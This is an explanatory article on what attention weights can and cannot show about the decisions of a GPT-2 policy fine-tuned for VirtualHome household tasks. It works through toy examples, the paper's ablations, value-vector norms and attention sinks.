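# What attention weights reveal about the decisions of a fine-tuned GPT-2 policy

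## GPT-2 as a policy, and what its attention weights are

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It was originally trained to predict the next piece of text in a passage, and it outputs a probability for each possible piece. Fine-tuning, or further training on a new task, can turn the same network into a policy, a model that outputs probabilities over actions such as "open the fridge" or "grab the milk".

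Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from one word of the input to another. For each word, a head computes a row of numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, which set how strongly that word draws on itself and on each earlier word. Software can save these weights and draw them as lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. When the thickest line ends at the word "milk" and the policy then grabs the milk, the drawing looks like a picture of the decision.

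*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs, and suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Plots of attention became popular, and by 2019 researchers were arguing over whether attention was enough to explain a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this dispute in its history of the field. To follow the argument for a policy, we need to know exactly what the weights are and where they are used in the computation.

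### Policies and behaviour cloning

An agent in a kitchen does not see the whole house. The milk may be behind a closed fridge door, or in the room the agent has just left. The standard description of such a setting has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and a set of observations, each of which shows only part of the state. Because the current view leaves things out, a good choice of action has to use the past as well. Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, who fine-tuned GPT-2 for household tasks in a simulated home, write the policy as

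π(a | g, h, o)

This is the probability of action a, given the goal g, the history h (all earlier observations and actions) and the current observation o.

One way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. Someone collects records of an expert doing the tasks, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts the expert's actions well. The quantity to minimise is

loss = − Σ ln π(aₜ | g, hₜ, oₜ)

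where aₜ is the action the expert took at step t and the sum runs over every step of every recorded task. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30.

This loss depends only on the action probabilities, so two networks with quite different attention weights have the same loss if their probabilities match. Training therefore doesn't directly reward readable attention weights. They may still be a good guide to the policy's choices, but this has to be tested.

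### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that takes in up to 1,024 at a time. Common words are usually single tokens. An unusual word like "kitchencabinet", an object name in the simulated home, is split into four, so attention to the cabinet might appear at any of four positions in a plot.

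GPT-2's pre-training, its first, general round of training, used about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total.

GPT-2 is older and smaller than the models that drive current agents, but it remains a popular test case because anyone can download its parameters and study its internals on a single graphics processor. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used 26 of its attention heads to explain how it picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. In 2026, *MechRL* described a method for finding the parts of GPT-2 small behind twelve behaviours, and *What Survives Distillation?* compared GPT-2 with a compressed copy that has half as many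 layers.

Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, which encodes the token and its position. Every layer then reads the vectors and adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. For any one position in GPT-2 small,

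final vector = starting vector + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 feed-forward layers

A layer never overwrites the stream, though it can cancel earlier information by adding its negative. (GPT-2 also rescales vectors before each layer reads them. Elhage and colleagues leave that step out of their equations, and the example below does too.)

In every layer, a feed-forward layer follows the heads and applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately. Only the heads move information from one token to another, so it is reasonable to look at them first. However, attention plots don't show what the feed-forward layers do, which according to Barez and colleagues includes much of the transforming of features and the retrieval of stored facts.

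GPT-2's causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a language model, this prevents the network from using the word it should predict. A policy built on GPT-2 keeps the mask, so the order of its input matters. If the goal comes after the observation, as in the input used by Li and colleagues, no attention head can carry information about the goal back to the observation tokens.

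### One head, step by step

Write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head has four matrices of parameters, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query for position i, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key for every position j up to i, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. In GPT-2 small both have 64 numbers.
2. It scores each pair with a scaled dot product, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query (so here √d is 8).
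3. It sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which is the causal mask, and turns the rest into shares with the softmax function: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). These shares are the attention weights. They add up to 1, and masked positions get exactly 0.
4. It computes a value vector for each position, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and takes the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. It multiplies by the output matrix, W_O rᵢ, which gives 768 numbers again, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

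Without the division by √d, the softmax would nearly always give almost all the weight to a single position. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, two scores would often differ by 8, which makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. They suspected that the softmax's gradients then become so small that learning suffers. Dividing by √d reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

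Now a head small enough to do by hand. The input has three tokens, "goal milk", "see milk" and "see apple", and each phrase counts as one token. The residual stream has four slots instead of 768, for milk, apple, goal and see. Queries, keys and values have two numbers each. The head's matrices follow simple rules:

- The query is (see, goal).
- The key is (milk + 2 × goal, apple).
- The value is (milk, apple).
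- The output matrix doubles both numbers and writes them into the milk and apple slots.

| Position | Token | Residual stream (milk, apple, goal, see) | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal milk | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | see milk | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | see apple | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Take position 3. The dot products of its query with the three keys are 3, 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.12, 0.71 and 0, whose exponentials are 8.34, 2.03 and 1, with a sum of 11.37. The attention weights are therefore 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The weighted sum of the values is

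0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.18 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) = (0.91, 0.09)

The output matrix turns this into (1.82, 0.18, 0, 0), which the head adds to the residual stream. This changes the vector at position 3 from (0, 1, 0, 1), which had an apple component but no milk component, to (1.82, 1.18, 0, 1).

The same arithmetic for the other positions fills in the attention matrix, with one row for each position that receives information:

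| | goal milk | see milk | see apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (goal milk) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 (see milk) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Row 3 (see apple) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Row 1 is all on one token because the mask leaves it nothing else.

The five steps divide into two jobs that use separate parameters. W_Q and W_K determine how much weight the head gives each position. W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from those positions and how the copied information affects the destination. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) merges the matrices in these pairs and writes the output at position i as Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, which is a weight times a copied vector, summed over positions. An attention plot shows the weights aᵢⱼ but not the vectors W_O W_V xⱼ that they multiply.

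The attention weights don't show whether the toy head pushes the stream toward milk or away from it. If we flip the sign of the output matrix and change nothing else, the attention matrix and its plot stay the same, but the head now adds (−1.82, −0.18, 0, 0) and pushes the stream away from milk.

### From the final vectors to an action

The original GPT-2 turns the last position's final vector into probabilities for the next token. A policy needs probabilities for actions, so its designers put an action layer on top. This layer takes as input either the last token's final vector or the average of all tokens' final vectors. Li and colleagues used the average, which is called mean pooling.

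Suppose the toy model has only this head, and its action layer uses the milk slot as the score for "grab milk" and the apple slot as the score for "grab apple", with a softmax over the two. At the last token, the scores are 1.82 and 1.18, so "grab milk" gets 66%. We can measure the head's contribution by ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output with a constant to see what changes. Without the head, the scores are 0 and 1 and "grab milk" falls to 27%, so the head determines which action is more likely.

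The head adds 2 units of milk at each of positions 1 and 2. With mean pooling, the averaged scores are 2.61 and 0.39, and "grab milk" gets 90%. With the head ablated, it still gets 58%, because two of the three tokens refer to milk. The attention matrix is the same as under the other readout, where the head changes which action wins, but with mean pooling the head only increases the winning action's lead.

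The readout also determines which rows of the matrix to plot. With a last-token readout, only the last row of each head in the final layer can affect the action, because the other rows update positions that are not used afterwards. In earlier layers those other rows still matter, because later heads draw on the positions they update. With mean pooling, every row of the final layer matters, so plotting only the last row, as someone used to language models might naturally do, leaves out the other n − 1.

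Mean pooling combined with a causal mask also favours the start of the input, because every row can give weight to the first token but only the last row can give weight to the last token. In the toy matrix, "goal milk" averages 0.85 across the rows and "see apple" 0.03, compared with 0.73 and 0.09 in the last row. *MEXA* (2024), a study of sentence representations, avoided plain averaging for this reason. But *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that the last-token readout got sharply worse as texts grew longer, while averaging held up better. Both papers study how to represent text, not how to choose actions, so they don't settle which readout suits a policy, but they suggest that the choice can affect the results.

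### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

People who plot attention usually want to know what the policy relies on. A policy relies on a feature of its input if changing that feature alone changes its action probabilities. The toy policy, with the last-token readout, relies on the goal, because replacing "goal milk" with "goal apple" lowers the probability of "grab milk" from 66% to 13%. It relies less on the second token, because replacing "see milk" with another "see apple" lowers that probability only to 56%.

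So in the toy head, the token with the larger weight also has the larger effect. But the toy head copies vectors of equal length from every position. In real heads the vectors differ in length, and some tokens get large weights regardless of their meaning.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often blur the two, and a policy offers a simple example of how they can differ. Suppose that in every expert record, the object named in the goal is also first in the list of visible objects. One policy could learn to read the goal, while another could learn to grab whichever object is listed first. The two can give identical probabilities on those records, so behaviour cloning cannot distinguish between them.

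Suppose the policy that always grabs the first object in view has a head that attends strongly to "goal milk", but the action layer ignores whatever this head copies. It would be plausible to explain that the policy grabs the milk because the goal is milk. This explanation is false, because if the goal were changed to apple and the milk stayed first in view, the policy would still grab the milk.

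Even a careful person may not spot the problem in the plot. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation, and people who don't understand it can only report what convinces them. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights don't show how the system reached any of its answers.

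Whether an explanation needs to be faithful or plausible depends on who will use it. Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate over attention typically assumes the user is a developer who wants to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. This developer needs a faithful explanation but not a plausible one, since the model may well work in ways that don't match human intuition.

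Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but these rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a strict yes-or-no standard is too demanding, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. By that standard, an explanation based on attention weights might be faithful enough for a policy's "grab" actions but useless for its walking.

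## The attention analysis of a GPT-2 policy for household tasks

Li and colleagues plotted some of the attention weights of a GPT-2 policy for household tasks to better understand how it makes decisions. The plots are in an appendix to their 2022 NeurIPS paper. The paper's success rates come from a small network of that time and don't show what language-model agents can do now. The paper is still useful because it also includes experiments on what such a policy needs to succeed, and we can compare the plots with those results.

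### The tasks and the input

In VirtualHome, a simulated home, an agent walks between rooms, opens and closes things, and moves objects. Its goal is a list of conditions with counts, so "Inside (milk, fridge): 1" means that one milk has to end up in the fridge. Each task combines two to ten of 59 kinds of condition. An action is a verb and an object, such as "grab milk". The agent can only handle objects in view, and it has to grab an object before it can put it anywhere, so the set of valid actions changes at every step. The agent fails the task unless it meets every condition within 70 steps.

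Li and colleagues also used BabyAI, a two-dimensional grid world where an agent with seven possible actions follows instructions like "put the blue key next to the purple ball". On such tasks, their policy succeeded 11.1% of the time after 100 demonstrations, 93.0% after 500 and 99.9% after 10,000. All the attention plots come from VirtualHome, however, so the rest of this section is about the household policy.

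That policy's input has three parts, in this order:

1. The observation, with one vector for each visible object.
2. The goal, as an English sentence made from a template, such as "put two apples inside the fridge".
3. The history, as template sentences about what the agent has already done.

The observation is the input least like ordinary text. For each object, the policy averages the vectors of the tokens in its name. The four tokens of "kitchencabinet" therefore become one vector, although they stay separate in the goal and the history. Six yes-or-no numbers describe the object's state (open, closed, on, off, clean or none), and another six give its coordinates and its displacement from the agent. Small trained layers process the state and the position, and a final layer combines the results with the name vector into a single vector, which takes the place of a token in GPT-2's input.

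After mean pooling, the action layer gives probabilities for the verb and the object. At test time, the policy takes the valid action with the highest probability.

The policy learned from an expert, a planning program with privileged information, such as a full view of the home and the effects of every action. The planner worked on one condition of the goal until it was met and then picked another. Li and colleagues recorded 20,000 of its runs for behaviour cloning and 3,000 more for validation.

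Li and colleagues tested the policy on several test sets, running 100 tasks under each of five random seeds for each set. It succeeded on 87.6% of familiar tasks, which were drawn from the same distribution as the training goals, and on 58.2% of novel tasks, which recombined familiar parts. For example, plates and fridges both appear in training goals, but a plate inside a fridge appears only in the test. They report that the policy beat simpler networks on the novel tasks by 43.6%. They seem to mean percentage points, since they also describe the gap between 58.2% and 47.0% as 11.2%. If so, the best of the simpler networks solved about 15% of the novel tasks.

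### What the plots show

Li and colleagues saved the attention weights from the policy's layers and heads while it chose actions. They visualized the weights with BertViz, a free tool that Vig (2019) built for inspecting models such as GPT-2 and described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Its head view shows the input tokens in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head in every layer, and the neuron view shows the query and key values used to compute the weights.

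The appendix has plots of three heads:

| Head | Where it appears | Objects it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 3 | Two different tasks | "wineglass" and "cutleryfork" in one, "pancake" and "chicken" in the other |
| Layer 2, head 1 | The step where the policy chooses "grab milk" | "milk", "pancake" and "chicken", all goal objects |
| Layer 11, head 4 | The same step | "milk" |

BertViz numbers layers and heads from zero, according to the instructions on its page in PyPI, a public index of Python software. Layer 2 is therefore the third layer, and layer 11 is the twelfth, which is the last in GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues don't give the size of their GPT-2, but the software library they used loads GPT-2 small under the name "GPT-2", so their model probably has 12 layers and 144 heads.

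One possible interpretation of these plots is that early heads attend to everything the goal mentions, a late head narrows this down to the object that matters now, and the policy grabs that object. This would be a sensible way to solve the task, and it would fit with how the planner works on one condition at a time.

Li and colleagues note that attention differs a great deal from layer to layer and that they can't interpret some of it. They write that the weights "just provide us an intuition" of how the model works, and they refer readers to the main paper for quantified results. Vig also cautioned in 2019 that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions. The PyPI page now has a similar warning and suggests saliency methods for people who want to know how the input affects the output. These methods are a kind of input attribution, which scores how much each part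 of an input contributed to an output.

The plots show exactly how those heads weighted the tokens at that step, because the weights come from the same computation that chose the action. We can trust that layer 11, head 4 gave "milk" a large weight, but we don't know how unusual this is or whether it affected the choice.

### Three heads out of 144

Anyone who looks through 144 heads for a pattern will probably find some that fit by accident. As an illustration, suppose that a head with no role in following the goal still has a 5% chance of attending mostly to goal objects on a given input. We would then expect

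144 × 0.05 = 7.2

matching heads. If the heads were independent, the chance of finding at least three would be about 98%. The 5% is invented, and real heads are not independent, but the example shows why three good-looking plots are weak evidence when we don't know how many others someone looked at. The search also gets easier if more than one pattern counts as a success. An object in the goal would do, and so would the object of the next action.

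Layer 2, head 3 is the strongest of the three cases because it appears on two tasks with different objects. If coincidences on the two tasks were independent, a given head would match on both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The expected number of such heads would fall to 0.36, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 30%, which is still not negligible. The two inputs also share sentence templates, so a head that responds only to the template would match on both.

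Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for language models. When BERT, a transformer language model released in 2018, is given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its averaged activations still correlate with whether a review is positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

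A standard correction would remove that result. The simplest one divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 144 heads, a head would count only if its pattern had less than a 0.035% chance of arising by accident. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a problem that a correction doesn't fix, where an effect is well above chance but also appears in a network with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on a randomised or partly trained network to check whether the finding changes. Its experiments concern activations, not attention plots, but the remedy would work for both.

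Vig found heads in ordinary GPT-2 small that pick out the items of a list, and a household goal is more or less a list of objects. A head in the household policy that attends to "pancake" and "chicken" might therefore have done the same before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues show no plots of the original model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the pattern came from pre-training or from learning the task.

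They also don't count how often each pattern occurs over many episodes. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, did this for a version of BERT that also has 144 heads. For each role that a head might have, they listed the tokens it should attend to and computed

bias = average weight on the listed tokens / average weight on all tokens

A head with no preference scores about 1. Suppose a policy's input has 150 tokens, six of which name goal objects, and the last token gives those six a total attention weight of 0.24. Their average weight is 0.04, the average over all tokens is 1/150, or about 0.0067, and the bias is the ratio of the two, which is 6.

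Pande and colleagues computed the score for every head on 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks. They assigned a role only if a statistical test showed that the head's mean score was above 3. Scores varied widely from input to input, so a few extreme ones could inflate an average, and one head whose average was high enough failed the test. A figure showing one or two hand-picked inputs is even weaker evidence than an average.

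Many heads also qualified for several roles. On average, 71% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as heads that attend to nearby words, because related words are often close together. The household plots are ambiguous in the same way, since a head that attends to goal objects might be attending to nouns in general, or to whatever follows a number word in the template. A count over episodes could separate these descriptions if it included sentences for which they predict different attention.

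### What a line to "milk" can mean

Even if a careful count confirmed that layer 11, head 4 usually attends to the object of the next action, this would be hard to interpret, partly because of how the policy is built.

Because of mean pooling, no single row of the attention matrix stands for the decision. Take an input of 150 positions again, and suppose one of them gives "milk" a weight of 0.9 while the others give it 0.01. The plot has one very bold line to "milk", but the average weight on "milk" is only

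(0.9 + 149 × 0.01) / 150 ≈ 0.016

For a head in the last layer, this average is a better guide than any single line, because the action layer receives the average, changed only by the last feed-forward layer and rescaling. Li and colleagues cropped their figures to make them readable, so we can't compute the average from them. The output of the two heads in layer 2 goes through nine more layers before it reaches the action layer.

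The order of the input also limits where the attention lines can start. Li and colleagues don't mention whether they kept GPT-2's causal mask, but the standard software applies it by default. With the mask in place, the observation tokens can't attend to the goal, so any line to a goal word has to start in the goal or the history. A plot in which goal words attend to other goal words may only show how the network processes the goal sentence, not how it relates the goal to what is in the room.

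The mask also makes the final vectors of the visible objects the same for every goal, which no plot would show. If 60 of the 150 positions are visible objects, 40% of the average stays the same when the goal changes. Any change in the policy's behavior then has to come from the other 90 positions, which can match the goal with the room by attending back to the objects. Someone looking for the decision would therefore be most interested in the lines from the goal or the history to these objects.

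Even if the bold line ends at the milk in the observation, the weight applies to the whole vector there, which combines the object's name, state and position. The head may be responding to the name, because the goal mentions milk, or to the position, because an agent about to grab milk has usually just walked up to it. A head that always attends to the nearest object would produce the same plot at this step.

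If the line ends at the word "milk" in the goal, position in the room no longer explains it, but position in the sentence might. Li and colleagues list the goal objects as milk, pancake and chicken. If the goal sentence uses that order, a head that attends to the first object in the goal would also attend to "milk". A single step can't distinguish such a head from one that follows the action. Later steps in the same episode could, since a head that follows the action should shift to the pancake when the agent does.

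Finally, an action consists of a verb and an object, and the plots only concern the object. They don't show why the policy chose "grab" when it could have walked to the milk or opened the fridge. Testing whether the head affects the choice of either part would require changing the goal or removing the head and observing what the policy does.

### The paper's own experiments

Li and colleagues did run experiments on what their policy depends on, although none of them involved individual heads. They trained new policies with some ingredient missing or changed and compared the success rates:

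| Policy | Familiar tasks | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy with English text | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Random words in place of English | not reported | 58.8% |
| Numbers in place of words | not reported | 57.8% |
| No pre-training | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2's weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Goal, history and observation each averaged into one vector | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Experiments like these are also often called ablations, but they differ from removing a head from a trained network because each row is a separately trained policy, which may have found its own way of doing the tasks. The results show what a policy needs in order to learn the skill, but not what the plotted heads contribute.

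In the random-word version, Li and colleagues shuffled GPT-2's vocabulary so that every token consistently stood for some other token. The goal of putting a fork on the table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In the version with numbers, they replaced each word with an integer and trained vectors for the integers from scratch. English led by about four points with 500 demonstrations, but with 20,000 all three versions performed about equally well.

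This result should make us cautious about plots that look meaningful because of the words in them. In the same head view for the random-word policy, the thickest line might end at "wise", and nobody would take that for a picture of a decision. Yet that policy succeeds just as often, and "wise" might be the word that replaced "fork". English labels make a plot easier to read, but they don't make it better evidence. The result also means that a policy can become this competent without using what GPT-2 knew about the word "milk", so a line to "milk" is not in itself a sign that the policy uses that knowledge.

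The policy without pre-training did 11.2 points worse on novel tasks but slightly better on familiar ones. Any attention pattern that explains the benefit of pre-training should therefore matter more on novel tasks. The appendix doesn't identify which test set its examples come from, so its plots can't show whether this is true.

In the frozen policy, Li and colleagues kept GPT-2's original weights and trained only the parts around it, such as the object encoder and the action layer. This policy is very close to the missing comparison with GPT-2 before fine-tuning, because its heads have exactly the parameters that pre-training gave them. If layer 2, head 3 also attended to goal objects in the frozen policy, the pattern would exist in a policy that solved only 17.0% of the novel tasks, and it could hardly explain the 41 points that fine-tuning adds.

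The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether the policy needs the kind of attention shown in the plots. There, the whole goal is averaged into a single vector, so a head can't attend to "milk" and ignore "chicken". Success on novel tasks fell to 2.0%, which supports the idea that the policy has to pick individual items out of its input when it meets a new combination. However, the change also merged all the observed objects into one vector and all the past actions into another, so the loss of separate goal words may not be what mattered most. The same policy still succeeded on 74.0% of familiar tasks, so a policy can do most of those without the kind of attention that the plots show.

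### Goal objects are not enough

Finding the goal objects is only a small part of the task, even if some heads do it reliably. Li and colleagues measured how small in another experiment, where they trained a policy without expert demonstrations. The agent explored the home, a program relabelled its failed attempts with the goals they had happened to achieve, and the policy learned from the relabelled attempts. For comparison, they tested a simple agent that picks at random among the valid actions involving an object named in the goal. If the goal is to put an apple in the fridge, this agent might grab the apple or open the fridge.

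This simple agent can always identify the objects the goal mentions, which is what the heads in layer 2 appear to pick out. It succeeded 0.8% of the time on familiar tasks, 0.4% on novel tasks, and never when objects were in unusual places. The policy trained without demonstrations succeeded 46.7%, 25.5% and 32.2% of the time on the same three test sets. These test sets had only one condition per goal, so the rates can't be compared directly with 87.6% and 58.2%. The full tasks, with two to ten conditions each, would presumably be harder for the simple agent.

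Knowing the goal objects isn't enough for an agent to do these tasks well. In one of the paper's successful runs, the goal is to put a fork in the fridge, and the fork is in a kitchen cabinet. The policy walks to the cabinet and opens it, although the goal doesn't mention a cabinet. The simple agent would never do this. A competent policy has to search places that the goal doesn't name, keep track of what it has already done and get the steps in the right order. "Grab milk" is one of the easier steps to explain, since the milk is in view and the goal mentions it. A plot of the step at which the policy decides to open a cabinet would be more informative, because no word in the goal indicates that choice.

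Plots of the attention weights during mistakes would be informative too, but Li and colleagues show none. They describe two kinds of failure. Sometimes the policy can't find the objects it needs, or finds them and doesn't use them. At other times it handles the wrong object. In one example, it puts cutlets in the fridge when the goal asked for salmon.

An attention plot for the step where the policy grabs the cutlets instead of the salmon would help show whether layer 11, head 4 follows the goal or the action. If the head attended to the salmon, its attention would be a poor guide to the action. If it attended to the cutlets, it would be following the action, and we would want to know why the heads that attend to goal objects didn't prevent the mistake. The step where the policy correctly grabs the milk can't separate these possibilities, because both kinds of head would attend to the milk.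 The policy's success rate was 58.2%, so it failed about 209 of the 500 novel tasks, which would have provided plenty of cases to examine.

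## Why a large weight inside one head can mean little influence

A head that reliably attends to the object of the next action could still have almost no effect on the choice, because the vector it copies from that object, such as "milk", may be very short. GPT-2's heads also give much of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. On a long input, many different sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output.

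### The length of the copied vector

Write f(xⱼ) for W_O W_V xⱼ, the vector that a head copies from token j. The size of that token's contribution at position i is the weight times the length of this vector, aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖. In the toy head, every copied vector had a length of 2. Now take the row for "see milk", which had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and shrink the vector copied from "goal milk" to 0.1:

| Token | Weight | Length of copied vector | Contribution |
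|---|---|---|---|
| goal milk | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| see milk | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

A plot of the weights would draw the line to "goal milk" four times as thick, although "see milk" contributes five times as much.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. Variation that small would rarely make a token contribute more than another with twice its weight, so it wouldn't overturn most readings of the weights.

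For some tokens, however, short vectors offset large weights. BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends. For these tokens, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more a head attended to a separator, the shorter the vector it copied tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that starts the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, weights are a fair guide to how much a head copies from words like "milk" but not from full stops.

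Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). In a goal like "put two apples inside the fridge", the attention weight on "the" may therefore overstate how much that word contributes to the head's output. An experiment in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) fits with this. Dangal and Shakya shifted the attention of several language models toward articles, prepositions and punctuation, and GPT-2's predictions didn't change measurably. They didn't measure vector lengths, though, so other explanations are possible.

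The differences in length come mostly from the head's own matrices, which stretch vectors more in some directions than in others. The vectors that enter a layer of BERT vary less in length, by about 12%, and GPT-2 rescales its vectors before they reach each head. An object in the household policy can therefore dominate a head only if its vector points in a direction that the head amplifies, not just because the object encoder produced large numbers for it.

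Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether including the length makes attention better at identifying which German word each English word came from, using a transformer they trained to translate German into English. In the best layer, the weights alone had an error rate of 29.8% against alignments made by people, and weight times length had 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. This is good evidence that the weights alone leave out useful information. But the alignments record which words correspond in meaning, and a translation model could rely on other words too, so the test doesn't directly measure faithfulness.

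The household policy's mean pooling makes the correction easy to apply in the last layer. The copied vector f(xⱼ) is the same for every row, so a head's contribution from "milk" to the averaged vector is

(average weight on "milk" over all rows) × f(x_milk)

If the weight is 0.016, the average from the earlier example, and the vector it multiplies has a length of 2, theLLM adds a contribution of size 0.032. Whether that is large depends on the size of the contributions from other tokens and heads.

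Neither a plot of the weights alone nor a plot of weight times length shows whether a contribution makes "grab milk" more or less likely. Two long contributions can also cancel each other out.

### Attention sinks

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token across 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In some heads, the share was more than 97%. Vig and Belinkov concluded that heads attend to the first token by default when there is nothing relevant elsewhere. They called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis.

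A first token that draws large attention weights is now usually called an attention sink, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The paper attributes these weights to the softmax, which makes each row add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is well suited to receive it because every later token can attend to it. If the first token's value vector is also short, a head that attends to it adds very little to the residual stream.

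Xiao and colleagues showed that the meaning of the first tokens hardly matters, but their presence does. They had Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, read a book of 65,000 tokens and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| What the heads could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
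| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without the first tokens, the heads had to spread the surplus weight over tokens with real content, and the model stopped working.

For GPT-2 small, researchers have now traced the sink to particular parameters. GPT-2 adds a constant vector b, the query bias, to every query, which the equations for the toy head left out. Before scaling, the score of position j is then

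(W_Q xᵢ) · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The second term doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers position j's score equally for every token that attends to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this term is unusually large for the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into one in which three of the 768 numbers are very large, and the resulting keys line up with the query bias. The effect on the weights can be large because the softmax is exponential. Among 40 tokens with otherwise equal scores, an advantage of 3.9 gives the first token 56% of the weight.

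Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of this mechanism while GPT-2 processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, and measured the average weight on the first token:

| Change | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first word's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Disable the three key-matrix columns for the enormous numbers | 0.367 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |

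Disabling three random columns instead had no effect. These results show that GPT-2's sink depends almost entirely on position rather than on the word.

Other models form sinks differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sink moves with the start-of-text token when that token is placed elsewhere in the input, according to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026). The same study found almost no sink at the first token in Pythia-1b. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that sinks appear in models without query biases, without feed-forward layers or without position vectors. Anyone correcting for sinks therefore has to find them in the particular model first.

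The function of sinks is less clear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing views. One is that a sink is a null position, which a head uses when no token is relevant. The other is that the model stores information there for later use.

Experiments with gates support the null view, which holds that sinks mainly allow heads to add nothing. A gate on a head's output lets the head add nothing without attending to a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that such gates reduce first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

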